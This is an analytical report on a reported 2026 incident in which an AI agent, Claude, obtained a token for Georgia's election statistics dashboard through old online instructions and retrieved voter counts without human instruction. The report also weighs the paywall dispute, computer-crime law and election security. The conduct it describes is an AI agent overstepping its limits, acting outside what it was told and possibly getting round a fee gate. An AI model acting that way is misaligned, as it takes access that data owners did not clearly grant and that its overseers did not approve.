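The most useful description of the data came from Anthropic's spokesperson, who told Wickert and Groves that it consisted of counts anyone could derive from the voter data the state sells. That data is the voter list, which a buyer can use to count registered voters by county, birth year, race or district, or to count the people who voted in the latest election, but not to count votes for a candidate.

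If the spokesperson was right, Claude retrieved numbers of voters, and "vote counts" was loose wording. This is an inference from one sentence by the company, and the state has neither confirmed nor contradicted it. The mistake would be easy to make because each voter casts one ballot, so the number of people who voted is also, in a sense, a count of votes.

Federal statistics offer examples of such figures. The *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), from the federal Election Assistance Commission's survey of election offices, puts Georgia's active registered voters at 7,174,961 on the day of the 2024 election. Of those who voted, 3,768,395 voted early in person, 1,239,125 at a polling place on election day and 268,751 by mail. Someone could produce all these numbers from records of who registered and who voted, without seeing any marked ballots.

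The state already publishes most counts of this kind for free. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Election Data Hub* page shows turnout in an interactive app, and the same menu links to pages for registration statistics, election results and voter list orders. The table shows which counts a buyer could calculate from a voter list and which the state already publishes.

| Type of count | Can a buyer derive it from the voter list? | Does the state publish it free? |
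|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | Yes | Yes, as registration statistics |
| People who voted in the latest election | Yes, from the last vote date | Yes, on the turnout map |
| Ballots taken in the latest primary, by party | Yes | Yes, on the turnout map since April 2026 |
| Votes for each candidate | No | Yes, on the results page |

Election results have their own page, separate from the turnout app. Because Georgia officials said the data came from the hub, this separation supports the inference that Claude retrieved counts of voters, but only weakly. An official might easily call the whole statistics section "the data hub".

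Basic totals are free, so a fee would matter mainly for more detailed counts, and nobody has said how detailed Claude's were. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many registered voters born in the 1990s live in each state House district. If the state publishes no such table, the researcher can buy the statewide list for $485, wait about two weeks for the file and count the entries. A dashboard that accepts detailed queries could return the same numbers in seconds.

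### The paywall dispute

On Sunday, October 25, Curi and Isenstadt attributed the paywall claim to both Georgia officials and Anthropic. Reuters attributed it only to a statement by Anthropic, and noted that the Secretary of State's Office had not answered a request for comment outside business hours. Neither report quoted Anthropic using the word "paywall"; the spokesperson's phrase was "normally available for a fee". Reuters credited Axios with breaking the story and may have taken the word from it, so the two reports may not be independent evidence.

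Anthropic's earlier report gives the paywall account some support. EconoTimes, a minor outlet, paraphrased the report as saying that the model found old online instructions for requesting a dashboard token and used the token to query a database "without paying the usual fee". Anthropic's own category for such cases, data "gated by a token or a fee", is close to this description. But the category would also include data behind a free token, so it doesn't confirm that Claude avoided a fee.

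The state's denial on Monday relied on a confirmation from Anthropic that there had been no bypass. Tech Times only paraphrased the statement, and no other outlet seems to have reported the confirmation, so it is hard to tell what Anthropic confirmed. It could have been that the data was free, or something narrower, such as that Claude never encountered a payment page.

Anthropic's spokesperson linked the fee to the information in the dashboard on Sunday, and to the voter data from which someone could derive the counts on Monday. Monday's wording is more consistent with the state's denial, since it does not suggest that the counts themselves cost anything. But the spokesperson did not withdraw Sunday's wording, and may just have been explaining why the retrieval was harmless.

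Axios updated its article at 6:50 pm on Sunday, 23 minutes after publishing it, and kept the paywall sentence. No later correction has come to light, nor has any public statement from Anthropic itself confirming what the state said the company had confirmed.

### Could both accounts be right?

Anthropic's mention of a fee and the state's statement that there was no paywall could both be true if the fee applied to the voter list and not to the totals. If the dashboard drew on the same records as the list, it contained information that the state sells, but Claude took only totals, which the state generally gives away.

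Perhaps the state charged nothing for the usual totals, but the way Claude queried the dashboard gave it breakdowns that a researcher would normally have to buy the list to calculate. In that case, Claude would have avoided a cost without getting past a payment page.

The state's price list supports this reading. It covers only voter lists, so it is hard to see what fee Claude could have avoided. Sinners also saw no reason to change the website, and an office that had just learned its site was giving away paid data would normally want to fix it. This second point is weaker if the loophole was in an old version of the site that the state had already retired. Bot Mutiny noted that it was unclear whether Georgia had changed how the dashboard issues tokens.

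Some of the evidence is harder to explain. Curi and Isenstadt attributed the claim of a bypass to Georgia officials as well as Anthropic, and officials who knew the totals were free would have had no obvious reason to make it. The "usual fee" in EconoTimes' paraphrase also sounds like a charge for using the database rather than for a separate file. The state might once have charged for access to the dashboard, but its published prices don't indicate this.

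A simpler explanation is that Anthropic made a mistake. Its staff may have read the transcript, seen that Georgia sells voter data and assumed that the price applied to the dashboard. If the state then objected, Anthropic could have agreed privately that there had been no paywall and chosen its words more carefully on Monday. That would explain both the changed wording and the state's claim, though no one has confirmed it.

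It seems more likely that Claude did not get past a payment page. The state, which owns the website, has denied outright that Claude did so, and its price list includes nothing that matches the supposed fee. Claude may still have saved Anthropic the price of a voter list, but the sum would have been small. Bot Mutiny found no fee amount in the parts of the Axios and Guardian reports it reviewed, but if the spokesperson meant the statewide list, Claude could have avoided at most $485.

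### Two meanings of "without authorization"

Axios wrote in its headline that Claude had accessed the data "without authorization", but in the article's first sentence it wrote "without human authorization". The longer phrase means that no person told the model to access the data, while the shorter one can also mean that the data's owner had not given permission. Most people would understand it the second way in a story about a bypassed paywall.

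An agent can have a person's authorization without the data owner's, as when an employee orders it to break into a competitor's database. It can also have the owner's permission without anyone's instruction, as when it opens a free newspaper article that nobody asked it to read.

Nobody disputes that Claude acted without authorization in the first sense. Anthropic said so itself, and the state can only learn from Anthropic what the researcher asked for. The lack of authorization was only partial, though, since the job did call for data from the website.

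Georgia officials were addressing whether the website's owner had permitted the access. Sinners's comparison of Claude with "anyone else in this country" amounts to saying that the state had. WSB-TV's description of the hub as open to "people and systems" also suggests permission, but the station did not attribute those words to an official. The office's statement counts as evidence because the office owns the website. However, the office also had a motive to interpret permission broadly, as the alternative was to admit, days before an election, that an AI system had got around a restriction on its website.

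The officials' statements do not settle whether Claude had permission, because an official who later calls data public is not necessarily saying that every way of accessing it was allowed.

### Was it a hack in the legal sense?

Raffensperger said that accessing public information "is not a hack". The laws that would apply do not depend on that word, and they cover access to a computer as well as the information on it. Someone who guesses a clerk's password to read figures that are also on the office's home page has still entered a computer without permission. Whether the counts were public is therefore relevant, but how Claude reached them matters more.

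The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet. "Authorization" here means the owner's permission, so an instruction from someone at Anthropic to make the request wouldn't count, although it would affect who could be guilty.

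The US Supreme Court interpreted the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia case. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled that looking up the plate for an improper reason did not violate the Act, because a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

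The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down. Under that test, Claude's purpose and its lack of instructions would not make the access illegal if the database was open to it. If the state reserved the database for paying customers, the gate was down and Claude went past it. The Court left open whether a gate has to be a technical barrier, such as a login, or can be a written rule, such as a "paying customers only" notice on a page that lets everyone in.

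*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) is closer to the Georgia case because it involved a program collecting data from a website. hiQ, a data company, copied profiles that LinkedIn users had made public, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. The federal appeals court for the western states found that the Act likely does not apply to pages open to everyone. It reasoned that access "without authorization" means getting past a requirement for permission, such as a username and password, which a public page does not have.

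That ruling would favor Anthropic if the hub gave every visitor a token, but the retrieval would look much worse if Claude bypassed a payment or login to get one.

hiQ has limits as a precedent. The court was deciding whether to protect hiQ while the lawsuit continued, so it did not finally settle whether hiQ had broken the Act. Courts in Georgia also belong to a different federal circuit and do not have to follow it. Neither ruling deals squarely with a gate that the owner meant to close but left open by mistake, which is one way to read the "loophole" in the old website.

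Raw Story's *Horror as rogue AI smashes through paywall to grab voter data* (2026) quoted Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary of Homeland Security, who responded to reports of a bypassed paywall by writing, "If done by a human, this would be a federal crime." Her comment would be reasonable about a person who knowingly got around a barrier meant to keep out people who had not paid, but wrong about a person who asked an open website for a token and received one.

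Her hypothetical human also intended the retrieval, and the real case has no such person. A court cannot convict Claude, so a prosecutor would have to look at the researcher or the company. According to Anthropic, the researcher asked only for public data. Raw Story quoted Holly Elmore, the head of the AI safety group PauseAI US, who blamed Anthropic's chief executive and employees, and an anonymous law professor's account that called for a criminal investigation of whoever had allowed the retrieval. Elmore's view is fair as a position on moral responsibility, but the Act requires intentional access without permission, and careless supervision of a model would not normally meet that standard. Courts have rarely had to decide when a company intends what its AI agent does.

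The basic federal offense is a misdemeanor, but it can become a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000 or if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A $485 list is far below that amount, although a prosecutor might argue that a company's internal project was for commercial advantage. To sue, the state would usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which would be hard for an office that sees no need to change its website.

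### Georgia's computer crime law

Georgia's Computer Systems Protection Act is broader than the federal law in its definition of use "without authority," which includes using a computer in a way that exceeds any permission the owner has granted. A court could read this to cover someone who is allowed to use a website but breaks its rules. *Van Buren* mostly removed such cases from the federal law. But the Georgia law also requires that the person know the use is without authority.

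Computer theft comes closest to applying. It covers anyone who knowingly uses a computer without authority, intending to take someone else's property. Data counts as property, and copying it can be enough even if the owner keeps the original. A prosecutor could argue that an employee who knew the state charged a fee for these counts, and sent an agent to get them another way, committed this offense, but Anthropic says no employee did that.

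The law's other relevant offenses are a poor match for what Claude reportedly did:

- Computer trespass requires an intention to delete or alter data or to interfere with its use. In *Kinslow v. State* (2021), Georgia's Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a city employee who had arranged for copies of his boss's emails to go to himself, because the copying had not hindered anyone's use of the data.
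- Computer invasion of privacy requires an intention to look at financial or personal data about another person. Totals for a county would not normally qualify.

Raffensperger's statement does not bind a prosecutor under either law, but it would badly damage a prosecution. To prove that Claude lacked permission, a prosecutor would probably need witnesses from the Secretary's Office, and the defense could cite the office's own public statements that anyone in the country could have done the same.

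### What a court would need to know

"Not a hack" is probably right in law, given what the state and Anthropic have said, but the probability depends heavily on how the token system worked. A court would want evidence on several points:

- whether the website checked for an account, a login or a payment before it issued the token
- whether other visitors could get a token in the same way, and whether the state knew about it
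- what the old instructions and the site's terms of use said, and whether the state had withdrawn them
- which query Claude sent, and whether the same counts were on the free hub at the time
- whether the site had refused an earlier request or shown Claude a notice about a fee
- what the researcher, and anyone else at Anthropic, knew while Claude was working

The state's server records and Anthropic's transcript should answer most of these questions, but neither has been made public. The messages between the company and the Secretary's Office might show exactly what Anthropic confirmed, which could help with the paywall dispute. Journalists could try to obtain the state's copies under Georgia's open records law, without waiting for a lawsuit.

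## Whether election security was affected, through the November 3 election

Even a lawful retrieval can reveal a dangerous security weakness. Someone who breaks into election computers might change voters' registrations, expose their private details, or alter ballots or counts. Each would require access by a different route than the statistics page where Claude got its figures. News that an AI system had used an election website could also damage trust in the results, even without an intrusion.

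### Changing a registration

Claude would have had to get into GARViS, the voter registration system, to change anyone's record. The Election Data Hub's turnout figures come from posted copies of election files, and altering those copies would change the Hub's charts without affecting anyone's registration.

GARViS runs on servers from the software company Salesforce and has its own logins. A presentation from the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2023) lists 600 active monthly users, more than 97 percent of whom used an app to confirm each login. An intruder who started at the hub would have to steal one of these users' logins and get past the app, or find a flaw in GARViS. Claude's token was for a dashboard, and neither Anthropic nor the state has suggested that GARViS would have accepted it.

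The registration system is still more exposed than the voting machines. County offices and check-in tablets reach it over the internet, so Governor Kemp's assurance about offline machines does not apply to it. The state has not explained how the hub gets its registration totals. If the dashboard queried the registration database directly, a mistake in its settings could in principle have opened a more direct route to it, although a statistics page normally has permission only to read data.

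Large-scale tampering would be hard to hide, because voters can look up their own records and people missing from the list would complain at check-in. The voter list audit that Raffensperger cited on October 26 offers weaker reassurance, because the auditors were checking the quality of the list, not looking for an intruder. *State Audit Proves Georgia is National Leader in Clean Voter Lists* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026), published on September 1, reported that at most 0.1 percent of registration records would have let someone vote despite an unverified identity, an invalid address or unverified eligibility.

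### Exposing private details

An intruder could expose private details without entering GARViS if someone had left a copy of its data on the website's server. A token meant for one dashboard might also give access to other tables if the state had set it up badly. Nobody has said publicly what else Claude's token would have given access to.

Andy Green, the Kennesaw State cybersecurity professor, looked into the hub and the website after the news broke. He told WSB-TV that sensitive information did not appear to be accessible and that "your voting record has not been compromised."

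Public data can threaten privacy when someone combines it with other data. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in August that a Princeton researcher had used public data to match Georgia voters to their ballots, and that the state had told counties to remove some of that data. That was a more serious privacy problem than any described in accounts of Claude's retrieval. Matching a voter to a ballot requires records of individual ballots, and Anthropic says Claude took only totals.

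### The Kennesaw State server

Green had dealt with a real exposure of Georgia voter data before. His university's Center for Election Systems used to manage the state's election technology. In 2016 Logan Lamb, a security researcher, found that anyone on the internet could open files on the center's server. Bajak and Foody (2017) reported that the server had left 6.7 million voter records and other sensitive files exposed. According to Kennesaw State University (2018), the exposed files included voter lists with full Social Security numbers and birth dates.

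Lamb told the center about the gaps, but the university acted only after a second researcher, Chris Grayson, found them too and told Green, The EDU Ledger reported. Green then reported the problem. The FBI opened an investigation on March 3, 2017, and by the end of the month the university said investigators had traced the breach to a "security researcher," according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

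The Kennesaw State files contained the kind of information that criminals use for identity theft, and anyone could access them for months. Anthropic and the state both say that Claude received totals that identify nobody. The Kennesaw State center also managed election technology, so an intruder there might have found a way to reach the voting equipment. Computer scientists called for an outside investigation into whether anyone had, though Bajak and Foody found no indication that this had happened.

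The state's first response to the 2017 exposure resembled its response to Claude. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the Secretary of State's Office, then led by Kemp, said nobody had breached its own database. That was probably true, but the exposed records were on the university's server. Likewise, the assurance that Claude stayed out of the registration system does not by itself rule out an exposure elsewhere. Green's examination and the reviews by the state and Anthropic are better evidence of whether one occurred.

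The Kennesaw State case also shows why server records matter. IVN's *Georgia Candidate For Governor Sued Over Election Security Breaches*, a less reliable account, reported that someone wiped the center's hard drives after voters sued over election security. If so, outside experts lost much of their chance to learn who else had opened the files. Whether anyone can later check the state's account of what Claude did will depend on whether the office has kept its logs.

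### Altering a ballot or the count

Georgians who voted in person in November 2026 made their choices on a touchscreen, which printed a paper ballot showing those choices in words and in a QR code. Voters could check the words before putting the ballot into a scanner, which counted the votes from the QR code. Voters marked only absentee and provisional ballots by hand, according to WABE's *A last-minute change to Georgia’s ballot QR code bill could steer voting* (2026).

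The state had planned to stop counting votes from QR codes by then. A 2024 law banned the practice starting July 1, 2026, but lawmakers did not fund a replacement. In June they postponed the ban until 2028, as The Current GA (2026) reported.

According to Atlanta Civic Circle (2024), poll workers in Cobb County print three copies of each precinct's totals, and staff load the votes from memory cards into computers that have no network connection. The figures first go online when staff upload them to the Secretary of State's results portal. A State Election Board rule, *Ga. Comp. R. & Regs. 183-1-12-.05*, forbids counties from connecting touchscreens, scanners or the computers that manage the count to the internet.

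An intruder on the statistics page therefore has no direct route to the count. An attacker could try to put malicious software on a USB stick or memory card and wait for a worker to carry it to a counting computer. Critics have warned that some counties reuse USB sticks between online and offline computers. A determined attacker might therefore succeed, but it would take far more than requesting a token and reading the returned data.

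Falsifying the results shown online on election night would be easier, because the results portal is on the internet. That could cause hours of confusion, but the printed totals and paper ballots would expose the error. Claude's retrieval also happened no later than October 8, before early in-person voting began, so there were hardly any votes for it to affect.

The voting machines did have security weaknesses, but these existed before Claude visited the website, and its token did not make them worse. In 2023 Georgia put off a software update that the federal cybersecurity agency had recommended. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in August that the state had still not paid for upgrades, which officials had estimated would cost $15 million to install. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the machines or manipulated a result.

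### The audit of the November results

The state checked the count with its largest risk-limiting audit so far. On November 12 state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce a random number that determined which batches of ballots counties would count by hand, so anyone tampering with the count could not have known in advance which batches would be checked. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) called it a "20-county" audit, but 20 was the number of contests audited.

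The Atlanta Focal's *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) relayed results from the state's audit report. The Secretary's Office commissioned VotingWorks, a nonprofit, to run the audit, which ended on November 18 and covered 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. Most audits of this kind look at one or two contests, but the auditors often checked the same ballot for more than one contest, for a total of 1,539,171 checks. The hand count matched the reported results in 99.98 percent of these checks, leaving about 300 discrepancies. Officials said this was within the margin of error for counting by hand.

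The audit used a risk limit of 5 percent, which means that if the reported winner of a contest had actually lost, the audit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of confirming the wrong result.

The hand count is useful because people read the words on the ballot while the scanners read the QR codes. If someone had altered the scanners' software or the QR codes, the hand count would have differed from the machine totals. Homan (2026) described the same comparison after the May primary in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*.

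If a touchscreen printed the wrong name and the voter did not notice, the audit would not catch the error, because the hand count would repeat it. Verified Voting, a nonprofit that tracks election equipment, recommends that most voters mark paper ballots by hand. It told WABE's partner newsroom that Georgia was right to move toward hand-marked ballots for 2028.

After the May primary, the state had also used software to read the words on images of all 2,081,900 ballot cards. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) reported 159 discrepancies and no changed outcomes in 1,785 contests. This method covers far more ballots than a sample, but it depends on software and images from the scanners.

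The larger November audit does not appear to have been a response to Claude. On October 22, three days before the retrieval became public, WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026) reported the increase from two audits to 20. The date alone does not rule out a connection, because the office had known about the retrieval for two weeks. But the dispute over QR codes had given Raffensperger a strong reason to expand the audits long before that, and officials said the audit was routine and did not respond to any specific concern.

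### What each review could show

The Secretary's Office, Anthropic and Green reached the same conclusion from different evidence. The table lists what each could examine.

| Reviewer | What it could examine | What it could not see | What it made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of State's Office | Its servers' records of requests, if it kept them, and the database behind the dashboard | Claude's full transcript, unless Anthropic shared it | Press statements |
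| Anthropic | The transcript of what Claude requested and received | The state's internal systems | A short description without Georgia's name, and a spokesperson's comments |
| Andy Green | The public website and hub in late October | The state's records, the transcript and any older version of the site | Comments to WSB-TV |

None of the three has published a log or a technical report. The closest thing to one is Anthropic's October 9 report.

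The available evidence shows more about what Claude did than about what it could have done. If the transcript and the state's records both show a token request followed by queries for totals, Claude did not take private records. Learning whether the same token would have given access to anything else requires testing the state's system as it was at the time. The answer matters for security because another agent, or a person with worse intentions, might try more queries than Claude did.

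Green was unlikely to excuse the state out of loyalty, which makes his finding somewhat more credible. He had helped expose a failure at his own university, and in 2018 he criticized state lawmakers for a bill that he thought would criminalize people who report security weaknesses. But he examined the site at least 17 days after Anthropic's notice, and the loophole that Anthropic described was in an old version. His finding is therefore good evidence about the website in late October but weaker evidence about the day of the retrieval.

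He told viewers that nobody had altered their votes, which looking at the website alone could not establish. His conclusion was still reasonable because it also rested on the website being separate from the voting machines.

### Whether the website needed changes

Sinners said the website needed no changes, which at first seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's concern about exposing vulnerabilities in the organizations' systems. If Georgia's website had a vulnerability, the office would presumably want to fix it.

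Both statements can be true if the vulnerabilities belonged to other organizations in Anthropic's report, or if the state had already retired the old version of the site. Sinners spoke in late October and might have seen no reason for further changes.

Anthropic and the state may also have disagreed about what counts as a weakness. Anthropic's staff saw their model get data by an unexpected route and called the route a loophole. The office may have seen a public website giving public totals to a visitor, as it was built to do. If so, it would have seen nothing to repair, even if the old instructions for getting a token were confusing.

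The statements would conflict only if the website was still giving out tokens for data that the state meant to restrict. This is less likely because the office had shown in August that it would restrict public data when it saw a risk. It told counties to take some data down after the Princeton researcher showed that public data could reveal people's votes. Its decision to leave the hub alone suggests that it saw no risk there, though it had an obvious interest in appearing unconcerned a week before an election.

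Small changes might still have been worthwhile, such as removing outdated instructions and posting rules for automated programs. These would have clarified what the next agent was allowed to do, without implying that Claude had broken in.

### What officials had expected from AI attacks

Election officials had been preparing for AI systems that could get into computers, but they expected deliberate attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company chose not to release it publicly. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that studies voting, warned in *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) that such models could let amateurs carry out attacks that had previously required a government's resources.

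The institute called this a difference of degree, not of kind, because a human expert could also have found the flaws that Mythos found. Existing defenses would therefore still help. Most states had protected their registration databases with measures such as extra login checks, network monitoring and regular backups. Nearly every vote now has a paper record, whereas about a quarter of votes in 2016 were cast on paperless systems.

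However, the analysis reported that the federal government had withdrawn much of its support for election security. It also reported that 75 percent of local election officials said their state or local government had not made up for the cuts.

The Georgia retrieval matches this description only partly. It involved a later Mythos model, but nobody was attacking the state and the model was looking for statistics. The retrieval did not really test the defenses that the Brennan Center described, since Claude did not try to enter a protected system. The case does add to the institute's list the concern that an office monitoring its network for hostile behavior may overlook an agent that finds an unintended route while doing an ordinary task. The state says it learned of the retrieval from Anthropic.

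### Trust, and what happened after October 27

Headlines alone could spread distrust. On October 27, the conservative website Townhall published *This Rogue AI Agent Helped Itself to Georgia’s Election Data* (Charles, 2026), which complained that nobody had informed voters for weeks. That complaint was fair, but the page's keywords misleadingly included "Voter Data Breach," a description the state had rejected the day before.

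The same day, 95.5 WSB reported that state officials were continuing to monitor cybersecurity concerns. Some of the people they were trying to reassure already doubted Raffensperger's office. Republican lawmakers had blamed him, a member of their own party, for keeping QR codes, and in June they removed him from planning the next voting system. He had also lost the Republican primary for governor.

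On November 3, Democrats won every statewide constitutional office, took control of the state House and re-elected US Senator Jon Ossoff. Keisha Lance Bottoms became the first Black woman elected governor of a US state. The losing side now had a reason to look for problems, and a rumor that an AI system had interfered with the election could have helped someone who wanted to challenge the results.

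No such challenge was known by early December. WSB-TV's report on the start of the audit and the Atlanta Focal's report on its results do not mention Claude. WSB-TV mentioned two unresolved matters, a runoff in south Georgia and the aftermath of a memory card mishap in Seminole County, neither with any reported connection to the statistics website. Raffensperger certified the results on November 20, and *It's official* (Tagami, 2026) reported that this made the Democratic victories official.

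No report describes the retrieval as an issue at polling places on election day, and none mentions a lawsuit, State Election Board case or legislative inquiry that cites it. The lack of reports is limited evidence, because a voter's question to a poll worker rarely makes the news and an agency can investigate without announcing it. Still, a prominent attempt to overturn a result because of Claude's retrieval would almost certainly have been covered.

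The June law that postponed the QR code ban also required hand recounts in certain close statewide races, but lawmakers worded it badly. The Coalition for Good Governance, a group that opposes QR codes, pointed out that, read literally, the law prohibited winning margins above 0.5 percent. That wording would have given a losing candidate a better basis for contesting the election in court than the agent's statistics query, because the candidate would not have had to explain how a query could change a vote.

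Trust may have been harmed even without a public challenge. No published poll appears to have measured whether the retrieval changed Georgians' confidence in the election. Some may have believed the "bypassed a paywall" headline and voted anyway, and others may have ignored the story. The audit gave people good reason to trust the count, but it could not show whether the office should have spoken sooner.
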